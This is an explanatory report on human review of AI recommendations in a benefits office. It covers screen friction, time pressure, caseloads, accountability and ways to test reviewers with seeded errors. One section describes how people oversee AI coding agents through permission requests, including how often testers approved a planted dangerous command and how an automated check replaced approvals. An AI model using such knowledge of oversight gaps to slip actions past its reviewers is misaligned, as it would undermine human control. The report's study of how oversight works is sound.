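| Records an override | 14 | 240 | 3 | 9 |

The times in this example are invented. On the old screen, an official takes six minutes to check the figure and override the refusal, but only three seconds to confirm it without checking. On the new screen, checking and overriding takes 29 seconds, and confirming takes 9.

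The system recommends refusing 300 claims, 60 of them wrongly. Confirming all 300 refusals without reading the files takes 15 minutes on the old screen and 45 on the new one. Checking the income in every file and overriding the 60 wrong refusals takes over 14 hours on the old screen and just under two and a half on the new one, which is nearly six times as fast.

Two of the changes add work, since she has to classify both payments even when she agrees with the system. This work can prompt her to check, because she can't classify a payment properly without looking at it, and it takes the same effort whatever she decides. The old form added work only when she disagreed, after she had already found the mistake. At best it could make her reconsider a correction, and it gave her no reason to look again at a refusal she was about to confirm.

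On the new screen, an official in a hurry can click "wages" twice without reading anything. The marks may also distract her from a third payment that the system overlooked, so the screen shows the whole month. The time she takes doesn't show the office whether she is checking well. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged the AI's figure correctly. For each screen, the office has to measure how many errors officials catch and how many correct recommendations they wrongly change.

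### The case against adding friction

A designer could reasonably keep the bank statement on the screen and drop the compulsory questions. Most of the time saved comes from removing steps, and answering the questions takes 30 minutes over 300 refusals, even if nobody learns anything from them. If the system is right about a file, the official has classified two payments unnecessarily. After a few hundred files she may classify them by habit, and the office will then have a record of careful checks that she didn't make.

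Added steps can also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert that nearly blocked a prescription and caused clinically important delays to treatment. A benefits screen that won't let an official grant a claim until every document has arrived could leave a family without money because one form is missing. The official needs a way to override such a block, perhaps with a note to a colleague.

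The office may also rely on friction when it should repair the system. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* warns against relying on corrections to make up for poor results. If the system keeps counting back payments as income, the office should correct the rule in the software before asking officials to classify thousands of payments by hand.

These objections are strongest against adding friction to every file. The office could begin by moving the evidence and shortening the override form, then measure how many errors officials still miss. If officials still confirm wrongful refusals with the bank statement in front of them, the office could add the questions about payments to refusals only, where the system is wrong one time in five. It could remove the questions if officials don't catch a larger share of the errors.

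## Giving reviewers time, manageable caseloads and authority

The new screen lets an official check an income figure in 20 seconds. A claim may also contain medical reports, tenancy agreements and letters, and checking the whole claim properly might take 12 minutes. An official whose manager expects 150 decisions a day doesn't have 12 minutes for each, even if every applicant could wait another week.

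### What extra time does for a reviewer

People may stay anchored on an AI's answer because adjusting away from it takes effort. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time helps them adjust further. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction shown for each student. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, so participants had a fair chance of noticing the error. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time regardless of how long they had.

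The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. Some groups had about 18 seconds per case on average, whatever the AI's confidence. Others had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9% in the four groups with AI, and 61.9% for people without it.

Extra time made a clear difference only when the AI was wrong and participants had been warned that its confidence was low. They then got 43.8% of these cases right, compared with 37.5% for people who had the same 25 seconds but no warning, and about 36% in the other two groups with AI. People without AI got 61.8% of the same cases right. No group saw the warning without the extra time, so the warning may explain most of the improvement. People who got more time on uncertain cases without knowing why also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions, perhaps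 because they spent longest looking at its worst predictions. An office that gives officials more time for some files should tell them why.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 participants prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by working through a set of rules. Half of them worked under time pressure, with one countdown for the whole 20-minute session and another that recommended 60 seconds per patient. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one.

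| Without timers → with timers | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| AI's answer first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

People in the second row worked almost twice as fast and lost three points of accuracy, but they did so by relying on the AI, and they followed its poor advice much more often. People who answered first took longer and stayed more independent. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would be pleased with the second row and miss the reliance on poor advice.

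In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with a timer, they kept working quickly once it was gone. If benefits officials behave the same way, an office that rushes them through a backlog in March can't assume they will review carefully in April. But the experiment lasted only 20 minutes, and officials would have longer to recover.

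Professionals also rely on AI more when hurried. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance averaged 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with a 10-second countdown. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one equally often in both conditions, in 19 of 280 estimates. In those cases, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but with so few cases the difference may be due to chance.

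More time does not always lead to better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated longer when more depended on the answer, but if anything they followed wrong advice more often. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) imposed a 10-second pause between the AI's recommendation and the person's final decision, but only when the person's trust in the AI was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance and made decisions more accurate. When trust was low, delaying the recommendation by 10 seconds with a message that the AI was thinking did not help. A pause probably helps most when a person is about to accept an answer and has something to check it against. An official who spends the time worrying about the consequences of a mistake may defer to the system.

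### How a caseload creates a deadline

The benefits official works 420 minutes a day. With 150 cases, she has 2.8 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can check 35 cases, or 23% of them.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general form of this calculation. If V is the number of decisions that need review, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' available time, they can cover C/(VL) of the decisions. When this ratio falls below one, either some decisions get no review or all of them get a less thorough one. In both cases, reviewers detect a smaller share of the errors.

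An office may not notice that its officials miss more errors when their caseloads grow, because it sees only the errors they find. Suppose an official handles 75 cases a day, 10% of the AI's recommendations are wrong and she catches 40% of the errors. She corrects 3 and misses 4.5. The office then doubles her caseload, which halves her time per case, and her catch rate drops to 20%. Her record still shows 3 corrections a day, but she now misses 12 errors.

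*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence of this kind of pressure from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. They probably grant more because a refusal takes more work to justify. In a benefits office, accepting the system's recommendation usually takes the least work.

### More staff, fewer cases or a declared sample

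Checking all 150 cases properly would take 1,800 minutes a day, so the office would need 4.3 officials instead of the one it has now. If it can't hire them, it could give the official only 35 cases a day, but the other 115 would join a queue. Some applicants in the queue would run out of money before anyone reached their files.

It could also make the check faster. The assistant in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cut review time by about a quarter. A saving of a quarter would shorten the benefits check to 9 minutes and let the official check 46 cases. That is less than a third of the total, but it is enough to cover all 45 refusals if the system recommends refusing 30% of claims, as in the earlier example.

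If the office can check only 35 of the day's 150 files, a random selection would contain 3.5 errors on average. Thirty-five refusals would contain 7, since one refusal in five is wrong, and a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful grant. The official might therefore check 30 refusals and 5 randomly chosen grants, so that the office also learns what errors occur in grants.

Officials may not decide by themselves to review only some cases. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI that graded tests mostly set out to regrade every test. Some then proposed concentrating on a subset, such as tests with zero or full points, unusual answers, and cases where a few missing points would make a student fail. Those are sensible choices, but an official with 150 files needs her manager's permission to leave the rest unreviewed.

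The office should then say openly that nobody reviews the rest, without suggesting that the rest are safe. *Counting the Bandages* recommends that anyone claiming a kind of task needs no review should first have about 3/q audits that find no errors, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. For a rate of 2%, that means 150 audits. In the earlier example, 40 of 700 recommendations to grant were wrong, or nearly 6%, so auditing 150 of them would almost certainly find an error. The office could honestly say that it lacks the staff to check most grants, but not that they don't need checking.

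A public statement like that is uncomfortable, and it does not settle whether the law allows the unchecked decisions. The usual alternative is to have an official sign all 150 files, which lets the same errors through while applicants wrongly believe that somebody read their papers.

### Reviews that took seconds or changed almost nothing

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that flagged claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was simple sorting software that sped up payment for routine procedures and that patients had already received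 the care in question. This response addresses whether the system blocked treatment, but does not explain how a doctor could assess a claim in about a second.

The evidence against UnitedHealth, another US insurer, is less direct. A class action filed in November 2023 concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used these estimates to override doctors' judgement, and that the very few patients who appealed won over 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract to go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the tool's error rate, because people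 with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

In 2014, Poland's labour offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer calculated each person's profile from an interview. The ministry presented the tool as advisory, and officials could change the profile. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they changed fewer than one in 100, for reasons that included lack of time and fear of their superiors. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government had introduced it.

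A low override rate doesn't prove that a review is nominal, because a careful official should seldom override a system that is right 99% of the time. But sorting people by their job prospects is hard, and a short computer interview could not plausibly have got it right that often. Cigna's review time of 1.2 seconds is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the system's accuracy.

### AI agents that ask for permission

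An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools to search files, run programs or send messages. Some agents ask a person to approve each step that could do damage. The agent waits until the person answers, so these decisions have no deadline, but the number of requests puts pressure on the person.

The best published figures come from the AI company Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them.

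Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people were reading the requests. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved, and missed only six that testers refused.

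Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The results show how often they caught a dangerous command but give no false-override rate. Even so, a real user would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to match the automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

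Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, and many interruptions supplied missing information or stopped an agent that was too slow.

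Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people checking the record of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects when the record was long and detailed. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster.

Users seem to be more critical of requests that cover more work. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught mistakes. But a plan gives users something substantial to judge, and they have to review plans less often than permission requests.

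Suppose an AI agent takes 20 steps to process a benefits claim, such as fetching tax records, writing to employers and updating the file. If it asked for permission at every step, 150 claims a day would produce 3,000 requests, and the official reviewing them would have 8.4 seconds for each. The office could instead let the agent read records freely and ask only before it does something hard to undo, such as stopping a payment or sending a refusal. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The share would be higher in a benefits office, where every claim ends in a decision, but the official would still have far fewer requests to read.

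### Who gets the blame

Making reviewers answer for their decisions can improve their attention. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students doing a simulated flight task that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not accountable.

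The benefits official is also accountable, but perhaps for how many cases she closes rather than for the errors she misses. Spatola argues in an opinion article that when officials have little time and must meet productivity targets, relying on automation becomes rational because questioning the system has more drawbacks than benefits for them. Which mistakes attract blame also matters, because an official who confirms a wrongful refusal can point to the system, as can a bail judge who follows a recommendation. If the office holds officials accountable by investigating only their overrides, they will learn to agree with the system, so it would also have to examine a sample of the recommendations they accepted.

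An official may also take the blame for errors she had no real chance to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains that the person in an automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An official who signs 150 files a day is in this position, and her signature protects the manager who set the caseload from blame.

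*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into five kinds, according to whether they lie in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Fatigue and automation bias are failures of the person, but too little time to react and too little power to intervene are failures of the workflow, which retraining the official would not fix.

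Chiodo and colleagues also argue that a system designed to be easier to explain makes responsibility harder to assign. They borrow from the theory of computation the idea of an oracle machine, a program that can send queries to an outside source and continue with the answers. Here the source is a person. In the simplest arrangement, she can only stop the program or let it finish. In the second, the program does its work and then sends her one query, and her answer is the result. In the third, the program and the person exchange queries and answers many times.

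The third arrangement reveals the most about how the system reached its result, because each question shows what the program was working on at that point. The processing between questions is still opaque. If the benefits system asks the official whether a payment is wages, then whether a certificate is valid, then how many people live in the household, and the claim is wrongly refused, the mistake could lie in any of her answers or in the processing between them. Each answer may also have depended on what the system had shown her. If she instead makes one decision at the end, it is clearer who made it, but the system's recommendation is harder to explain.

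Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. An office can at least reduce it by recording each question, what was on the screen and what the official answered. An investigator could then often find the step that went wrong. But whether the official could reasonably have answered differently also depends on her time and training.

### Authority to disagree

An official who has time and finds an error still needs the power to act on it. The Polish officials formally had that power. In practice, an official needs to be able to override the system easily and hold a file overnight without missing a target. She also needs to be able to stop a decision when she knows that something is wrong but not what the right answer is, because recognising an error can be much easier than correcting it. Chiodo and colleagues point out that common designs expect the person to correct the output, which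 requires her to be as good at the task as the machine.

An official can't change the rule behind a repeated error herself, so she also depends on the system's developers. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among people, including professionals' relationships with one another, with the developers of the system they use, and with the people their decisions affect. Banks worries that a system's confident scores and fluent text will make professionals less likely to ask one another for advice, and so less able to develop the expertise that oversight requires.

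Banks makes this argument in an essay, and it is hard to reconcile with Skitka's finding that pairs of students made as many errors as individuals. But Banks is writing about how people learn their work over years, which the flight experiments did not test. An office can act on part of the argument with few resources, by giving officials an hour a week to compare doubtful files and a named developer who must reply when they report a pattern. At 12 minutes a check, the caseload has to fall by five files a week to make room for that hour. If the manager still expects 150 decisions a day, officials will soon stop attending.

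## Testing whether the review catches errors

Even when officials have enough time and full authority, their office may not know whether they find the AI's mistakes. Managers may be tempted to judge the review by the number of overrides, since the office's software probably counts them.

### What 50 overrides can mean

The override rate alone doesn't show whether an official catches the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 claims and an official overrides 50 of its recommendations, a rate of 5%. If all 50 were wrong, she corrects 50 errors and the office gets 950 decisions right (95%). If all 50 were right, she replaces 50 right answers with wrong ones and the office gets 850 right (85%). If she picked the 50 at random, she would correct about 5 errors and introduce about 45, and the office would get about 860 right (86%).

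Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out this range for any decision with two options. If the AI is 90% accurate, an official who overrides more than 200 of 1,000 recommendations always makes the decisions worse, because at most 100 of her overrides can correct an error and the rest introduce one. With fewer overrides, the result depends on which recommendations she overrides. They score her choice from 0 to 1, according to where the accuracy falls between the worst and the best possible for that number of overrides. With 50 overrides, she can end up with between 850 and 950 right decisions. If she ends up with 910, the score is 0.6, because 910 is 60% of the way from 850 to 950. This means 30 of her overrides corrected an error and 20 introduced one.

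A high score does not guarantee a useful review. In one hypothetical example, the AI is right 70% of the time and people override 70% of its recommendations. They correct every error, which gives the top score of 1, but they also override more than half of the AI's right answers, so only 60% of the final decisions are right.

An office can use the same equations as a shortcut to count how many overrides helped and how many did harm. Suppose officials override 58 of 1,000 recommendations, and a check of the files shows that the number of right decisions rose from 900 to 922, a gain of 22. The officials corrected 40 errors, which is half the sum of 58 and 22, and their other 18 overrides turned right recommendations into wrong decisions. This method works only when each decision has two options.

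### Measures that need the right answer

To measure the catch rate and the false-override rate, the office needs files for which it knows the right answer. It should also have officials decide some comparable files without the AI, to find out whether its advice helps them.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two further measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. Both require the official to record an answer before she sees the AI's. Relative AI reliance is how often she switched to the right answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

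In the earlier example, an official would decide 850 of the 1,000 claims correctly without the AI, and her errors are independent of the AI's. They are therefore both right about 765 claims and both wrong about 15. Only the AI is right about 135, and she takes its advice in 108 of them. Only she is right about 85, and she keeps her answer in 34 of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
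| Override rate | 61 of 1,000 recommendations | 6.1% |
| Catch rate | 34 of 100 wrong recommendations | 34% |
| False-override rate | 27 of 900 right recommendations | 3% |
| Final accuracy | 907 of 1,000 claims | 90.7% |
| Relative AI reliance | 108 of 135 claims | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 34 of 85 claims | 40% |

The relative measures leave out the 780 claims on which the official and the AI agreed from the start. Raees and Papangelis explain that her acceptance of those recommendations doesn't show whether she can tell good advice from bad, since she may have reached the same answer on her own. But an applicant whom both wrongly refuse still loses the money. The office therefore needs the catch rate to know how well the review protects people, and can use the relative measures to find out why the review fails. Here, the official gives up more than half of her correct answers when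 the AI contradicts them.

Asking officials to record their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation also changes the review. If they normally see the recommendation at once, the test measures a different procedure from the one the office uses.

A single combined figure can hide a failure to catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people corrected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. Reporting only one of the two relative measures can also mislead, because they can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features,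 but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking officials how much they rely on the system is much easier than testing them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported reliance and following the AI's advice, so people's answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. People who reported relying on the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. High self-reported reliance in a benefits office might therefore come from officials who read the AI's reasons and skip the bank statement.

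Even a perfect correlation would not show whether that reliance is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may trust a system highly because its outputs tend to match her own views, whether or not those views are right. Someone else may distrust the system but follow it anyway, perhaps because she has no time to check. The office can still use a questionnaire to learn whether officials find a screen confusing or are afraid to override the system.

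Published experiments can't replace a test in the office. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and there is little research on how people oversee AI in their jobs.

### Four ways to test a review

The office can place seeded errors, which are known mistakes, among real cases and count how many the officials correct. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, suggests that the tester establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy and introduce a single known change. In the benefits office, two experienced officials could verify a closed claim. The tester could then add a back payment to the AI's income figure and change its recommendation to a refusal. The protocol also compares neutral instructions with an explicit request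 to audit. If officials miss the back payment in ordinary work but find it when asked to look for a mistake, they have the knowledge but are not checking. If they miss it both times, they may not know the rule.

Seeded errors measure only the catch rate, and an official who overrode every recommendation would catch them all. So the test also has to include files whose recommendations the office knows are right.

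A blind second review tests whether officials catch the system's own errors. A second official decides a random sample of files without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first official's decision. The sample must include files where the first official accepted the recommendation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, because only those can contain missed errors. This method is slow. To include about 50 wrong recommendations, the office would need to review 500 files, which would take 100 hours at 12 minutes each. Someone also has to settle disagreements, because the second official may be wrong. An official who is right 85% of the time without AI makes about 15 mistakes in 100 files, while a good first review leaves about 8.

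Later outcomes take less work to collect. Year-end tax records may show that an applicant earned less than the AI calculated, and a successful appeal may reveal a mistake. But this information arrives months late, and the office won't have it for every applicant.

Finally, the office can run a trial in which it decides at random whether an official sees the AI's recommendation for a claim. The office can also measure the AI's own accuracy without letting it decide any claims alone, by recording every recommendation and later checking how many were right. But the trial has to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 88% to 92%, the office would need about 880 claims in each group, and would have to establish the right answer for every claim.

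### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer should report it, and the system then tells her that it was a test. Many countries require airports to use the method. Under European Union rules, many airports must retrain officers who fall below a minimum detection rate, and these officers must pass an image test before they return to screening.

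Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers detected 88% of the inserted test images. The researchers had 51 officers rate 600 of these images and, after correcting for how the sample was chosen, estimated that 34% of the airport's test images looked unrealistic. Some weapons appeared to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would leave them. The estimate was 65% for images where the weapon lay among loose items in a tray and 8% for those where it was in a bag. Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons the officers would find. Detection rates on the test images may still be good enough for comparing officers, because those who do better on these images also do better on a certification test.

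It is harder to establish whether the method improves detection, partly because the US government keeps performance data secret. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. In the paper's own laboratory experiments, students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding trials that always contained a target raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. The improvement seems to come mainly from making the targets feel more common.

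In another of their experiments, people looked for two different letters. When all the added trials contained the same letter, detection of the other did not improve. If this also applies to reading files, officials in an office that seeds only back payments may become good at finding those but no better at noticing expired medical certificates. The catch rate in the office's test would then be too high for errors in general. The seeded errors should therefore resemble the system's real mistakes, in roughly the same proportions.

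### Seeding without changing the work

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and Becker and colleagues cite evidence that this happens to trained radiologists and airport officers too. A test in which half the recommendations are wrong is therefore likely to overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work, where one in ten is wrong.

Adding 50 seeded errors to 1,000 ordinary claims raises the share of wrong recommendations from 10% to 14%. Adding 200 raises it to 25%, so the office should spread 200 errors over about 4,000 claims instead. A more accurate AI requires a lower proportion of seeded errors. If the AI is right 98% of the time, adding 50 errors to 1,000 claims raises the error rate from 2% to 6.7%. Spreading them over 10,000 claims keeps the rate at about 2.5%, but ten officials who each check 35 files a day would need about six weeks to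 finish the test.

Officials also must not be able to recognise the test files. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a long-standing worry in forensic laboratories that analysts behave differently when they know they are being tested, which may inflate their accuracy. In a 1977 study, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory in Houston disguised its tests. Staff invented suspects and submitted evidence in the names of real police officers. They also wrote with the wrong hand, because analysts had noticed that the handwriting was too neat. Analysts recognised 51 of the 901 test cases they completed by the end of 2018, some because the fingerprints were too good and one because a crowbar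 had prints where nobody would hold it. The laboratory encouraged analysts to report their suspicions by offering a gift card for spotting a test, and charged $1 for a wrong guess.

Hundl and colleagues report that the analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. This is reassuring, but the cases may not have been hard enough to expose a weak analyst. The tests did reveal procedural faults, such as a failure to tick the box that would have sent an item for fingerprinting.

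A seeded error must not cause anyone to lose their benefit. It is safest to use a copy of a closed claim with an invented name, so that no real applicant is waiting for the decision. The Houston laboratory limited its fingerprint tests to property crimes and searched only a local database, which kept staff members' prints from being registered as evidence in state and national databases. The benefits office needs to give each test file a marker that officials can't see. The marker must stop payments and letters, keep the file out of official statistics and prevent developers from training the AI on it.

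Officials with time to investigate will also contact other people. If an official calls an employer about a payslip in a test file, someone on the testing team has to answer, or a real employer will say the applicant never worked there. Houston avoided a similar problem by telling police officers when a test used their names. The office should tell its officials that it runs such tests, without saying which files are tests.

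### How many seeded errors are enough

If officials catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors, so with 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, it is about 7 points.

Comparing two screens takes even more seeded errors. With 50 on each screen, the margin of error for the difference between their catch rates is about 19 percentage points, so a new screen that raised the rate from 60% to 70% could easily look worse than the old one. If ten officials share 50 seeded errors, each gets only five, which is far too few to rank them. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If all 50 were versions of the same back payment, the office would learn little about how well the review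 catches other errors.

Measuring the false-override rate takes many more files. If the AI is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, review improves accuracy only if the false-override rate is below 6.7%. If the true rate is 2%, a test with 50 right recommendations has a margin of about 4 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from one who is close to reducing accuracy. With 900 right recommendations, the margin is about 1 point. The office can obtain that many from ordinary claims by investigating all the overrides and a random sample of the other claims.

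### When the right answer is disputed or unseen

Experienced officials may disagree about whether a medical report shows that someone is unable to work. When the Houston laboratory had second examiners compare bullets and cartridge cases without seeing the first examiner's conclusions, the two reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 cases, though they always agreed after discussion. An office could have several officials judge each file independently and calculate catch rates only for files on which they agree. But those are probably the easier files, so the catch rates will overstate how well reviewers do on all files.

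For the disputed files, the office can measure the AI's influence without deciding who is right. It could give two groups of officials copies of the same closed files, with the AI recommending that one group grant the claims and the other refuse them. If officials grant 70% of the claims in the first group and 40% in the second, the recommendation changed the outcome in about 30 of every 100 claims. Some influence is reasonable when the AI is usually right, but if the difference is close to 100 percentage points, the officials are adding almost no judgement of their own.

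Other decisions have a right answer, but for some people nobody ever learns it. Nobody sees what the defendants whom the bail judges detained would have done if released, and a bank never finds out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. The benefits office can't judge its refusals by appeals alone, since a refusal letter that is harder to understand might also reduce the number of successful appeals.

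The office can reopen a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. A bank could lend to a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly have rejected, and treat the losses as the cost of the test. A court can't release dangerous people to check its accuracy, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, it can compare strict and lenient judges, as the researchers did with the bail judges. Where none of these tests is possible, an institution should report the best and worst results consistent with what it knows.

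### What a failed test should trigger

Before the test, the office should set the pass mark and decide who must act if the review fails. Suppose the system makes 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000 claims, and officials correct 20% of the wrong ones but wrongly change 3% of the right ones. They correct 20 errors and add 27, so the review makes the decisions slightly worse.

If officials keep missing back payments, the urgent task is to protect current applicants. The office can hold every refusal that involves an unusually large payment until a second official has checked it. Switching off the AI, an option in an example by Gaube and colleagues, helps only if officials decide those claims better without it. The office also has to reopen similar refusals made since the last successful test, because some of those applicants are probably still without money they were entitled to.

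It then needs to find out why officials missed the error. If most of them missed the same one, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the caseload or the training than any one person. US airports must immediately take an officer off screening duty if she misses a prohibited item in a covert test, and she cannot return to it until she has completed retraining. This is understandable when one miss could let a bomb onto an aircraft, but even a good benefits official will miss some errors, so a single miss is a poor reason to remove her.

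Test results are of little use if nobody follows up on them. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that in one year nearly 14% of airports had sent no threat image projection results to the national database. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, also did not track whether airports acted on the recommendations from its covert tests. When an outside contractor repeated those tests at 40 airports, officers did worse than in the tests by local staff, and the agency suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. A later GAO audit found that the agency had improved its covert tests but still needed to address the weaknesses they exposed.

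After the 2016 audit, the agency planned to reassess airports 30 to 60 days after they submitted a plan to correct a failure. A benefits office could set a similar deadline and retest with new files, since officials may remember the old ones. If the officials still miss the errors, the office should correct the system's rule or give those claims to specialists before sending the officials for more training.

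## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled over months

A review process that passes a test in January may fail the same test in July. Officials may have stopped looking closely because they seldom find anything wrong, or they may have forgotten how to assess a claim themselves. They may also work as before while the system makes more mistakes because of drift, meaning that applicants, documents or benefit rules have changed since its developers trained it.

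### Telling the three apart

Suppose that in January the system is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and officials catch 40% of its errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct recommendations. The other columns show invented results for July under each process.

| | January | Less attention | Less skill | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the system gets right alone | 900 | 900 | 900 | 870 |
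| Seeded errors that officials catch | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Claims officials get right without the system | 85% | 85% | 78% | 85% |
| Right decisions after review | 922 | 902 | 902 | 905 |

Final accuracy, in the last row, is almost the same in all three cases, so an office that measured only that might send its officials for training when the software needed repair. The office also needs to measure the first row with a random sample of files, the second with seeded errors, and the third with a test without AI.

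The test without AI has to use equally difficult files each time. The office could randomly split a set of closed claims and use half in January and half in July. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 78%, it would need about 480 files in each half. With ten officials, each would review 48 files per test, which would take nearly ten hours at 12 minutes a file.

Inattention and loss of skill can also reinforce each other. An official who stops reading medical reports because the system is usually right about them may no longer know how to read one after a year.

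### Attention when errors are rare

In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they gave up searching sooner.

Reviewers see fewer errors when an AI is more accurate. In the earlier example, the system was right 98% of the time, and the official caught 8 of its 20 errors (40%). If seeing so few errors halved her catch rate, she would correct only 4 and still wrongly override about 20 correct recommendations.

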